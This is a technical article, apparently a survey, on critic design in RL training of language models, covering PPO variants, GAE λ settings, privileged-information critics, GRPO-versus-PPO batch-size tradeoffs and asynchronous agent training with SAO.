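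The second cause Yuan and colleagues proposed is that the final reward decays in the critic's own targets. At λ = 0.95, the outcome directly affects the targets for only the last hundred or so tokens. It affects earlier targets through the critic's later predictions, once previous updates have corrected those. Each update moves the correction back roughly 20 tokens, so a critic that couldn't generalize would need hundreds of updates to carry it through an 8,000-token response. Yuan and colleagues therefore set λ to 1 for the critic's targets and kept a lower λ for the policy's advantages. They argue that a critic can average out noisy targets, while noise does more harm to a policy gradient.

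They call PPO with both changes VC-PPO, and report that it raised AIME accuracy from 5.6% to 49.0%, but these figures come from different length limits. VC-PPO scored 49.0% (listed as 48.8% in the paper's results table) with a limit of 16,000 tokens. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, PPO scored 5.6% and VC-PPO scored 41.9%, which is still a very large gain of 36 points.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the policy's λ while keeping the critic's at 1:

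| λ for the policy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

They report that a separate test, without the split between the two λ values, also scored 29.4%. Two of its other three scores match the λ = 1 run too, so it is probably the same run. If so, the test shows that the policy benefited from a λ slightly below 1. It doesn't show that a pretrained critic needs λ = 1 for its targets, because no experiment used a pretrained critic with targets at λ = 0.95.

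### What an arbitrary critic does to the gradient

Yuan and colleagues also claim that GAE can use any value function without biasing the policy gradient. They write the advantage as GAE's weighted average of returns minus the current prediction, $V(s_t)$, then drop the last term. Dropping it is correct because it is only a baseline. But when λ is below 1, the returns also contain the critic's later predictions, whose errors can push training towards the worse token, as in the example with tokens X and Y.

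The claim therefore holds at λ = 1, where those later predictions drop out, but not for an arbitrary critic at a lower λ. VC-PPO requires only the narrower point that the critic and the policy can use different values of λ. The derivation does support this, because the bias comes from errors in the predictions, not from the difference between the two values.

### Adapting λ to the length of the response

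VAPO, a later recipe from many of the same researchers, chooses λ separately for each response. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, give the rule for a response of $L$ tokens as

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

In the credit of the first token, the final reward then has a weight of about

$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}\Big)^{L} \approx e^{-1/\alpha},$$

which no longer depends on the length. Qi and colleagues use α = 0.4, which gives e^(−2.5), or 0.082. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, chose λ = 0.999888 so that the final reward would keep 40% of its weight over 8,192 tokens. That corresponds to an α of about 1.09.

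| Setting | Weight of the final reward, 1,000 tokens | Weight, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.95 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 2 × 10⁻²²³ |
| λ = 0.99 | 0.00004 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| α = 0.4 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| α = 1.09 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In theory, the rule can slightly bias the credit even with a perfect critic. With a fixed λ and exact predictions, later TD errors average zero and add only noise. When λ depends on the final length, and long responses succeed more or less often than short ones, those errors no longer average exactly zero.

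Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the policy's λ should be below 1. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles, Venkatraman and colleagues got clearly higher rewards with 0.999888 than with 1. They point out that earlier studies compared 1 with much lower values, such as 0.95, so they could have missed a narrow range that works. In *Start Classifying* (2026), a study of a different kind of critic, λ = 1 worked best for the policy. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the critic based on log-odds, reran VAPO on two models. On the smaller model, VAPO scored 32.0% and PPO scored 34.6%. On the larger, VAPO scored 37.6% and PPO scored 37.5%. VAPO also includes other changes, so these results are only weak evidence against its rule for λ.

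### Building a stable recipe step by step

To find the causes of instability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A sound training method should reach almost full reward on such a small, easy set, so a failure suggests a fault in the method. They then changed one component at a time and kept the earlier changes.

Training with ordinary PPO collapsed even at λ = 1. Replacing its update rule with DPPO, which limits how far each token's probability can move, made training stable. Lowering λ to 0.99, so that the critic's predictions entered the credit directly, made it unstable again. The 0.99 setting was kept as a stress test for the changes to the critic.

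The first of these was to bound the predictions. An ordinary critic can output any number, including a "probability" of 1.3. At λ = 1, a correct response would then receive a credit of 1 − 1.3 = −0.3, and training would make it less likely. Qi and colleagues pass the critic's raw output $z$ through a function that stays between 0 and 1:

$$V = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan z.$$

An output of 0 gives a prediction of 0.5, and an output of 10 gives 0.97. The extreme predictions disappeared and the training reward approached 1.

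Next they trained the critic on final rewards, as in VC-PPO, instead of on targets with λ = 0.99, and training became more stable and faster. This is evidence for using final rewards as targets, which the VC-PPO experiments don't provide.

They then stopped normalizing the advantages. Many PPO programs subtract the average advantage in a batch and divide by the standard deviation. As the policy comes to solve nearly every problem, true advantages shrink towards zero, and the updates should shrink too, but normalization prevents this. If the standard deviation falls to 0.02, a pure-noise advantage of 0.01 becomes 0.5. Subtracting the average can also make a small positive credit negative. With raw advantages, the training reward was about the same, and accuracy on AIME 2025, which the training set didn't cover, held up better.

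The last step was the length-adaptive λ with α = 0.4. A fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on AIME 2025 declined after an early peak. With λ = 1, accuracy did not decline in this way, but learning was slower. The adaptive rule gave the best compromise.

A test that rewards memorizing 1,460 problems could favour changes that don't help elsewhere, so the larger experiments matter more. Qi and colleagues trained the same model on about 40,300 problems and two 30-billion-parameter models on another mathematics dataset. The comparison critic used outcome targets and the adaptive λ, and lacked only the full recipe's bounded predictions and raw advantages. The full recipe did better in all three cases. On one of the larger models, the comparison run stopped improving on AIME 2025 after about 100 steps. Removing the bound from a successful run slowed learning and lowered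 accuracy, while normalizing the advantages again did only slight harm, so the evidence for bounding is stronger than for raw advantages.

### How explained variance can mislead

Developers often judge a critic by its *explained variance*,

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T_t - V(s_t))}{\operatorname{Var}(T_t)}.$$

Explained variance is 1 if the critic's predictions match their targets perfectly and 0 if they do no better than a constant. In Qi and colleagues' runs with λ = 0.99 targets, it quickly approached 1 while training remained unstable. Such targets consist largely of the critic's own earlier predictions, so a critic can score well by staying consistent with them.

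Suppose a critic predicts 0.9 throughout one response, which fails, and 0.1 throughout another, which succeeds. Far from the end of a long response, the targets at λ = 0.95 are also about 0.9 and 0.1, so the explained variance is close to 1. The errors against the real rewards are −0.9 and +0.9, which gives an explained variance of 1 − 0.81/0.25 = −2.24, much worse than a constant prediction would achieve.

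Measuring against real rewards removes this problem but leaves others. Suppose the policy solves half of the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A critic that predicts 0.9 or 0.1 from the prompt and keeps the same prediction at every token has an explained variance of 0.64. Its predictions separate easy prompts from hard ones but contain no information about individual tokens. Adding 0.2 to every prediction wouldn't change the score, because a constant error doesn't affect the variance.

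Even a perfect critic can have a low explained variance. If every prompt has a success rate of 50%, the critic's explained variance at the first token is zero, because nothing yet distinguishes the successes from the failures.

### Giving the critic the answer

The critic isn't part of the finished model, so its input during training can include information withheld from the policy. Qi and colleagues tested a critic with the reference answer in its input. The prompt already determines the answer, so the true values don't change, but they become easier to predict because the critic can compare a half-finished solution with the answer instead of solving the problem itself.

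At λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline. Venkatraman and colleagues state that such *privileged information* $z$ then leaves the gradient unbiased if it is independent of the current token given the prefix. The proof is the same as for ordinary baselines, with $b(s,z)$ in place of $b(s)$. A reference answer meets this condition because it is fixed in advance. Other responses to the same prompt, and their rewards, also meet it because the policy sampled those responses independently. The rest of the current response and its reward don't, since the current token may have influenced them.

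Venkatraman and colleagues tried this with a 4-billion-parameter model, always at λ = 1, so that the extra information could help only by reducing noise:

- On Reasoning Gym, the critic saw the correct answer. They ran this with one response per prompt and with eight.
- On CodeIO, which asks for a program's output or a suitable input, it saw the other three responses in the group and their rewards.
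- On Sudoku, where the policy filled in one cell per turn, it saw the solved grid.

The privileged critic led to a higher reward than an ordinary critic in all four settings. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where an ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to tell whether a partly filled grid can still lead to a solution. The gain was small on Reasoning Gym with eight responses. The explained variance, measured against real rewards, followed the same order, so it was a useful guide to the gain in these runs.

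Giving the critic more information didn't always improve the policy. In Qi and colleagues' small test, showing the critic the reference answer sped up learning, but accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked earlier and then fell, which suggests overfitting. On the larger dataset, the answer improved both training speed and AIME accuracy. When a model graded open-ended responses against a rubric, showing the critic the rubric raised its explained variance but didn't improve the policy.

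*Le Critique* also has a remedy for a critic that is still unreliable early in training. The method, TETHER, mixes the critic's prediction with the average reward $b$ of the other responses in the group:

$$b^{\text{TETHER}} = (1-\rho)\, b + \rho\, V(s_t).$$

If the other responses average 0.4 and the critic predicts 0.8, a ρ of 0.25 gives a baseline of 0.5. The program starts with ρ = 0 and refits it after every batch to predict the rewards as well as possible. Minimizing the squared error gives

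$$\hat\rho = \frac{\sum (r - b)(V - b)}{\sum (V - b)^2}.$$

TETHER smooths this value over time and applies it only to the next batch. Applying it to the same batch would make the baseline depend on the rewards it is supposed to predict, which would bias the gradient. TETHER gave higher rewards than an ordinary critic on all four tasks tested, including one that used Lean proofs. On Sudoku, the ordinary critic did worse than the group average, and TETHER made up only part of the difference.

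### Tracking changes along a response

A critic can predict the outcome fairly well overall and still miss when a solution goes wrong. In one example, the model falsely claimed that x = 0 was the only solution, which made success very unlikely, yet an ordinary critic's prediction of success rose by 0.036. Wang and colleagues found that the share of predicted changes with the right sign fell over training from 50.3% to 45.9%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

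One likely reason is that all prefixes of a response have the same target, and an ordinary critic makes a separate prediction for each prefix. It can greatly reduce its error by recognizing which prompts and responses are likely to succeed, without learning where in a response the chance of success changes.

Wang and colleagues' method, TPPO, builds the changes into the critic. At each position the network outputs a number $c_i$, and the prediction is

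$$V(s_t) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} c_i\Big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. If the first three outputs are 0, 0.8 and −2, the running totals are 0, 0.8 and −1.2, and the predictions are 0.50, 0.69 and 0.23. The critic trains on the final reward with the cross-entropy loss, $-r\log V - (1-r)\log(1-V)$. For a response of $T$ tokens, the gradient for one output is

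$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_i} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=i}^{T}\big(V(s_t) - r\big).$$

Training therefore adjusts each output using the errors of all later predictions. The method needs no extra responses and no labels for individual steps.

Across seven mathematics tests, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 41.6% accuracy when trained with TPPO and 34.6% with PPO, while an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 45.9% with TPPO and 37.5% with PPO. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on scientific programming scored 73.1% on LiveCodeBench with TPPO and 57.6% with PPO. But it had scored 61.9% before training, so part of that gap comes from PPO lowering the model's score.

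#### Large policy gains from a small critic gain

To isolate the effect of the critic's design, Wang and colleagues also trained different critics on the same fixed policy. Sign accuracy was 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the cross-entropy loss and 52.7% for the cumulative critic. This two-point improvement seems too small to explain the policy's accuracy gains of 7.0 and 8.4 points.

A second measure seems to offer an explanation. When policy and critic were trained jointly, the sign of TPPO's advantages agreed with a sampled reference 15.3 to 19.9 percentage points more often than the sign of PPO's after the first checkpoint. The reference advantage is the final reward minus the success rate of 128 continuations from the prefix. If all 128 match the response's outcome, the reference is exactly zero. A critic's advantage estimate is almost never exactly zero, so the comparison counts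 a disagreement. At other prefixes, any prediction between 0 and 1 gives the right sign, because the reward is 0 or 1.

The measure therefore depends heavily on how often the outcome was still open. A rough indicator is the share of intervals in which the sampled success rate changed at all, which was higher in TPPO's responses:

| Training step | TPPO's lead in intervals with a change | TPPO's lead in advantage sign accuracy |
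|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 200 | 13.8 | 15.3 |
| 300 | 14.8 | 16.6 |
| 400 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| 500 | 19.0 | 19.4 |

The two columns are nearly the same. Most of the apparent gain in credit assignment probably comes from the kind of responses each policy generated, not from the accuracy of its critic.

The accuracy of TPPO's individual predictions is a better explanation. The main experiments used λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline. The noise in the gradient then depends on how far each prediction is from the true value, and only indirectly on whether the prediction rises or falls between two prefixes. On AIME responses, TPPO's predictions were closer to the sampled values at every position that Wang and colleagues tested.

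The loss function and the bounded output also contributed. An ordinary critic with a bounded output and the cross-entropy loss improved on PPO, though by less than TPPO did, which fits Qi and colleagues' results. The cumulative critic with a squared-error loss deteriorated early, so the cumulative design doesn't work on its own.

Small improvements can also build on each other during joint training, since each policy update affects the data for the next critic update. TPPO's lead in tracking changes grew to 3.9–6.8 points, partly because PPO's critic got worse. TPPO's policy gradients were also smaller. The gains most plausibly came from steadier training with a better baseline. Better tracking may have added to them, but the experiments don't show by how much.

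### Predicting a distribution

The critic in *Start Classifying* predicts values by classification. It divides the range of possible values into 101 bins and outputs a probability for each. It is trained with cross-entropy against a smooth distribution centred on the final reward, which also gives some probability to nearby bins. The average of the bin values, weighted by their predicted probabilities, is the single number that PPO needs, and the policy update doesn't change.

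On five mathematics competitions, this critic raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 15.9% to 18.7%, and pass@256 from 38.5% to 48.1%. A critic with only two bins, for success and failure, raised pass@256 to 45.7% but had an average accuracy of 15.5%. A critic with 101 bins but no smoothing averaged 14.9%. Neither classification nor extra bins alone explain the gain in average accuracy. The two-bin critic's lower average seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that cross-entropy alone improved PPO, but the two studies used different models and training recipes, and the drop was only 0.4 points.

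*Start Classifying* presents balanced advantages as a sign of a better critic. On AIME 2024, an ordinary critic gave wrong responses an average credit of −0.60 and correct ones only +0.23, while the categorical critic gave about −0.46 and +0.46. But balance isn't the right goal. If a share $p$ of responses is correct, an accurate critic's advantages average zero, so

$$p \times \text{(average credit of correct responses)} = (1-p) \times \text{(average penalty of wrong ones)}.$$

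The advantages of correct and incorrect responses should be equal in size only when half of the responses are correct. A critic that always predicts 0.5 would also make them equal, but its predictions wouldn't help distinguish responses that will succeed from those that will fail.

The direct measurements are more convincing. The categorical critic had a 19% lower Brier score than the ordinary one when their predictions were compared with success rates from 256 continuations per prefix. The difference was largest where the true chance of success was below one half. There, the categorical critic scored 0.121 and the ordinary critic 0.296. The ordinary critic overestimated the chance of success for responses that were likely to fail, which made the penalty for those failures too large.

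### Letting the critic reason

An ordinary critic has to judge a partial solution in one pass through the network. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that this may be impossible for some problems. A transformer of fixed depth can carry out only a limited number of sequential operations, and theorists have constructed decision problems whose values are believed to require more. Writing intermediate steps removes that limit. The argument concerns worst cases and doesn't show that ordinary mathematics problems are among them.

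Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy, with ten runs for each size. Ordinary critics didn't become reliably more accurate with size, and their errors varied widely between runs. *Generative critics*, which write out their reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10, were more accurate at every size, and their accuracy increased with size.

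The generative critic first imitates reasoning that GPT-5 wrote about partial solutions. It then trains by reinforcement learning on the reward $1 - (r - \hat v)^2$, where $\hat v$ is the critic's score divided by 10. Its prompt includes the policy model's size and recent average reward, because a stronger model is more likely to complete the same partial solution correctly. The trained 8-billion-parameter critic reached a mean squared error of 0.051, compared with 0.129 for GPT-5, which had the same information but no training on the task.

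Shan and colleagues also asked critics to pick the best of several possible next steps:

| Number of candidates | Guessing | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The ordinary critic did better than guessing here, unlike in Wang and colleagues' test. Choosing between alternatives at the same point is closer to what a policy gradient needs than judging successive prefixes of one response, so a critic that judges prefixes poorly may still give some useful credit.

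However, the smallest possible change in the generative critic's score is 0.1, and most reasoning steps change the chance of success by less than that. The critic can detect a serious mistake, but it rounds off the effect of an ordinary step.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the generative critic averaged 51.9% on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO. Each training iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation as with standard PPO. The gain in accuracy was small even though the generative critic had cut the ordinary critic's squared error on AIME 2024 problems by more than half. TPPO improved tracking only slightly but produced a large gain in the policy. A critic's accuracy on a fixed set of prefixes is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help in training.

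## Choosing between a critic and a group of answers

DeepSeek's published reasons for choosing GRPO were largely practical. According to an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, a critic is usually about as large as the policy, so training one takes a lot of extra memory and computation. PPO is also very sensitive to λ. On MATH, it did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source programs, but nearly as well at λ = 1. GRPO took less memory and computation and was easier to set up, but the comparison doesn't show that it trains a much better model than a well-tuned PPO.

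Many later comparisons tested only one batch size, the number of responses used in each policy update. Wei and colleagues varied batch size, λ and task length in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better with small batches, and GRPO caught up as batches grew.

### Bias, noise and batch size

Every response gives a noisy estimate of the policy gradient, and the training program averages these estimates over the batch. Write $g$ for the true gradient, $\hat g_B$ for the average over $B$ responses, $b$ for its bias and $V$ for the variance of a single estimate. The mean squared error is then

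$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_B - g\|^2 = \|b\|^2 + \frac{V}{B}.$$

A batch four times as large cuts the second term to a quarter, because independent errors partly cancel. The bias is the same in every estimate, so averaging doesn't reduce it. With λ below 1, a critic typically lowers $V$ but adds some bias.

Common optimizers such as AdamW largely ignore the length of the gradient, so Wei and colleagues focus on its direction. A method's *alignment*, $c$, is the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and the true gradient, and equals 1 when the two point the same way. Its *noise scale*, $\nu$, is the variance divided by the squared length of the average gradient. The expected cosine between the gradient from one batch and the true gradient is approximately

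$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Larger batches bring this figure closer to $c$ but can't raise it any further. Dr. GRPO has an alignment of 1, because subtracting the group average changes only the length of the average gradient. Suppose that its noise scale is 4,000. Suppose also that PPO has an alignment of 0.9 and a noise scale of 1,000 with heavy bootstrapping, and 0.98 and 2,000 with light bootstrapping. The expected cosines are then:

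| Batch size | Dr. GRPO | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 1,024 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 65,536 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Setting the expressions for two methods equal gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO. With $k$ for the square of GRPO's alignment divided by PPO's, it is

$$B^* = \frac{\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - k\,\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{k - 1}.$$

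In this example, the crossover comes at about 11,800 responses with heavy bootstrapping and 46,500 with light bootstrapping. With light bootstrapping, both methods are close to their limits by then, so a training run would probably show a tie. At λ = 1, PPO also has an alignment of 1, so if its critic lowers the noise, GRPO can approach PPO but never overtake it.

Wei and colleagues tested this account on two standard simulations, a pendulum and a running robot called HalfCheetah. They estimated the true gradient from about two million trajectories, far more than is practical with a language model. The formula predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.015 for the pendulum and 0.003 for HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah, PPO had lower alignment than GRPO at every checkpoint after the early updates, but a lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, PPO had lower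 alignment without a lower noise scale.

### Where GRPO caught up

Wei and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 mathematics problems. For longer tasks, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to use a computer terminal for up to 64 turns. GRPO and PPO used the same total number of responses per update, but GRPO drew up to 16 per prompt and PPO drew only one.

PPO had the benefit of recent critic repairs, including pretraining and a λ that depends on length. A higher α means less bootstrapping. In the first token's credit, the final reward had a weight of about 0.00005 at α = 0.1, 0.14 at α = 0.5 and 0.51 at α = 1.5. The average test scores were:

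| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
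| | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best PPO variant led by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 points at 16. At batch sizes of 1,024 and above, GRPO tied with the two lightly bootstrapped variants and beat the heavily bootstrapped one. In the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, and all three methods were within 0.6 points of one another at 2,048.

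GRPO's deficit at the smallest batch size has another cause. Its four responses formed two groups of two, and a pair is useful for training only when one response is correct and the other is incorrect, which happens at most half the time.

PPO's critics also received information that the policy did not, such as the reference answer, but this hardly affected the results in mathematics. With α = 1.5, removing that information from the critic changed average test scores by no more than 0.3 points.

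The terminal results are less certain. Wei and colleagues trained each terminal model only once, and the reported errors measure variation between repeated tests of the same model, not between training runs. They also used only one starting model for mathematics and one for terminal work, so the batch sizes at which GRPO caught up may not hold for other models.

### Longer tasks need larger batches

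A simple bound explains why longer responses can make the gradient noisier. Each token adds one term to a response's gradient. Given the prefix, that term averages zero, so the terms for different tokens are uncorrelated and the expected squared length of their sum is the sum of their expected squared lengths. If each of these is at most $C$ and the reward lies between 0 and 1, a response of $T$ tokens has

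$$V \le C\,T.$$

A task twice as long may therefore need a batch twice as large to keep the relative noise the same, if the true gradient doesn't change much. This is an upper limit, and real noise can grow more slowly.

In the simulations, GRPO's noise scale rose with the number of actions, but not proportionally. On HalfCheetah, it was 144 with 5 actions, 1,949 with 25 and 4,032 with 200. On the pendulum, the batch size at which GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO also rose with length, from 4 to 256 and then 65,536. On HalfCheetah with 200 actions, lightly bootstrapped PPO still outperformed GRPO at a batch size of 65,536, the largest tested.

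These critics were useful mainly as baselines. On a scale from 0 to 1, PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size. A little bootstrapping therefore made almost no difference in the simulations, though it might when training on text.

The language-model results fit the same pattern, but less clearly than the headline batch sizes suggest. With α = 0.5, GRPO caught up between 256 and 1,024 responses in mathematics and between 512 and 2,048 in terminal tasks, so the ranges overlap. With α = 1.5, the range for mathematics was 64 to 256, well below the range for terminal tasks. The two settings also differ in model, domain and training procedure, so length may not be the only cause.

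### What a critic saves and costs

A critic adds computation to each update but can reduce the number of responses needed. In the terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and 128 responses per update scored 33.8 and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed 512 responses per update and 342 GPU-hours to reach a similar score of 32.9. The PPO estimate excludes about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the terminal PPO runs shared. Adding all of that pretraining to this one run would bring its total to about 141 GPU-hours, less than half of GRPO's.

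At a batch size of 2,048, the result reversed, and GRPO matched both PPO variants with 18–29% less computation. Generating responses made up about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU-hours in the terminal runs. A critic reduces total computation when it avoids enough of that generation, but not when the developer can run a batch large enough for GRPO to match it.

Larger batches also have diminishing returns. When the batch is much smaller than the noise scale, the expected cosine grows with the square root of $B$, so four times as many responses only double the progress from one update. On mathematics problems, increasing GRPO's batch from 1,024 to 4,096 raised the score on held-out problems similar to the training set from 55.1 to 56.8 but didn't improve the test average.

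Wei and colleagues cite ScaleRL, a study of how reinforcement learning scales with computation, for the finding that larger batches train more slowly at first but reach higher final performance. Gradient noise plausibly explains this. Early in training, a small batch gives a useful direction with little computation. In the pendulum runs, however, the true gradient shrank and the noise scale rose sharply once the score levelled off. If language models behave similarly, small batches late in training mostly produce noise. The best batch size also depends on the learning rate, which Wei and colleagues did not vary with batch size in the language-model runs.

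### Why long agent tasks revived critics

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands and reading their output. One attempt at a task may take a few minutes and another an hour, so many processors sit idle if training waits for the whole batch. Asynchronous training avoids this by updating the policy on finished responses while others are still in progress.

GRPO fits this arrangement poorly because it can't calculate a group average until the slowest response to the prompt has finished. Meanwhile, the policy keeps changing, so the finished responses become increasingly outdated. A critic can assign credit to each response as soon as it arrives. It also works when an environment allows only one attempt, as with a live user request.

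*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with a method called SAO, which trains on one response per prompt. Its critic starts from large-scale pretraining and receives two updates for every policy update, with its attention layers frozen. SAO also ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much since the model generated them, a technique the next section covers.

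SAO skips a tool's output when it computes GAE, because the policy didn't write those tokens. Suppose the critic predicts a 50% chance of success just before the last token of a command, and 80% after the tool's output. The last token of the command then has a TD error of +0.3, regardless of the output's length.

Skipping the tool's output prevents extra decay. At λ = 0.999, a 2,000-token output would otherwise reduce the weight of every later TD error to 14% of its former value. At λ = 1, skipping would make no difference, because the predictions within the output would cancel. Hou and colleagues claim that skipping filters out the randomness of the tool's response, but it does not, because the 80% prediction still depends on what the tool returned.

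Hou and colleagues tested SAO on a 30-billion-parameter model, using a Python tool for mathematics and a software agent for SWE-bench Verified:

| Test | Standard GRPO | GRPO with SAO's masking | SAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 84.2 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 54.8 | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| HMMT November 2025 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 55.8 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | 27.0 | 29.8 |

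Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and its scores come from just before the collapse. Most of SAO's lead disappears when GRPO uses the same masking. The remaining lead of 2.8 to 4.3 points is the fairer measure of SAO's other changes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the critic, because each SAO batch had 128 different prompts, whereas each GRPO batch had 16 prompts with eight responses each. Both used 128 responses per update, a size at which Wei and colleagues also found PPO ahead on long tasks.

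SAO's lead over GRPO depended on how Hou and colleagues trained the critic. With one critic update instead of two, SAO's score on BeyondAIME fell to 69.8, below GRPO's. Training the critic's attention layers as well reduced SAO's AIME score to 90.6, also below GRPO's. Replacing the critic with a simpler baseline, the average of the last eight rewards for each prompt, gave scores of only 79.8 on AIME and 55.3 on BeyondAIME. SAO therefore needs a good critic to outperform GRPO with one response per prompt.

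Assigning credit to each token instead of to a whole turn also seems to have helped. After 400 steps, SAO scored 89.8 on AIME with token-level credit, while two versions with turn-level credit scored 87.3 and 85.8.

Hou and colleagues report that SAO was part of the agent training for GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active at a time. This shows that a developer could use the method at that scale. They don't report a comparison with GRPO on that model, so the use of SAO there isn't evidence that it was the better choice.

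### Starting with an untrained critic

Because SAO's pretrained critic isn't public, *Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the method with a critic that starts as a copy of the policy and trains for only ten steps before policy updates begin. The paper compares this version, called LiSAO, with GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model, averaging results over three years of AIME problems.

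When the model solved problems in a single response, LiSAO trailed GRPO by 9.9 points at step 100 and 11.1 points at step 200, but only 1.7 points at step 500. When the model could use a Python tool over several turns, LiSAO trailed by 6.0 points at step 100 and led by 1.4 points at step 500.

Bai and colleagues attribute the early deficit to the untrained critic. When policy updates began, the critic's explained variance was about −3 on single-turn problems and −5 on tool use, much worse than a constant prediction. It reached zero by about step 36 on both. This explains the deficit on tool use well, because LiSAO fell behind there immediately. On single-turn problems, however, the gap in training accuracy opened only after about step 50. An explained variance just above zero may still be too low, since a critic at that level barely improves on a constant, whereas a group average reflects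 the difficulty of each prompt.

The proposed remedy, Li²SAO, begins with groups of eight responses. The policy receives ordinary group credit, while the critic learns to predict each response's reward minus the group average. An extra loss trains the critic to rank successful responses above failed ones. Once it does this reliably, training switches permanently to one response per prompt and GAE. The switch came at step 142 for single-turn problems and step 137 for tool use.

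| Average accuracy at step 500 | GRPO | LiSAO | Li²SAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn mathematics | 63.6 | 61.9 | 67.0 |
| Mathematics with Python | 61.8 | 63.2 | 64.6 |

The critic can't explain all of Li²SAO's advantage over GRPO. On single-turn problems, Li²SAO already led by 7.4 points at step 100, before the switch, when both methods were using group credit. The main difference between their policy updates was that only Li²SAO used SAO's masking. Unlike Hou and colleagues, Bai and colleagues didn't test GRPO with the same masking, so their results support starting SAO with group credit more strongly than they support replacing GRPO.

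On eight GPUs, Li²SAO took 28.9 hours to complete 500 steps of single-turn training, while GRPO took 36.4 hours using its faster division of GPUs between generation and training. For tool use, Li²SAO took 33.1 hours and GRPO took 39.6. The mean age of Li²SAO's training data, measured in policy versions, also fell sharply after the switch, which supports the argument about waiting for groups. Part of the time saved on single-turn problems may come from shorter responses, because GRPO's responses grew longest later in training.

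These savings don't necessarily contradict Wei and colleagues' finding that GRPO needs less computation at large batch sizes. Wei and colleagues excluded GPU idle time, while Bai and colleagues measured total training time with 128 responses per step. Training with a critic can therefore use more computation and still finish sooner if it avoids long waits.

### A guide to the choice

A developer without enough memory for a critic has to use a group of answers or another sampled baseline. Otherwise, the choice depends on batch size and task length together. The batch sizes below come mainly from models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, so they are starting points for a trial rather than fixed limits.

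| Condition | Favours a critic | Favours a group |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Up to a few hundred responses per update | About 1,000 or more for short tasks, or 2,000 for long ones |
| Task length | Many turns, with one reward at the end | A single response of a few thousand tokens |
| Rollout cost | Expensive responses, very uneven finishing times, or only one attempt per prompt | Cheap responses that finish at about the same time |
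| Memory | Room for a second network about as large as the policy | No room for a second network |
| State of the critic | Pretrained, or enough training time for it to catch up | Untrained, especially early in a run |

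## Updating the model and watching the run

Once each token has an advantage, the training program uses the advantages to update the weights. The policy gradient from the opening section would be enough if the program sampled fresh responses for every update. But generating responses takes most of the time in a long run, so developers usually sample thousands at once and split them across several updates. After the first update, the policy being trained differs from the one that generated the responses.

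### The probability ratio

The program corrects for this difference with the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one,

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

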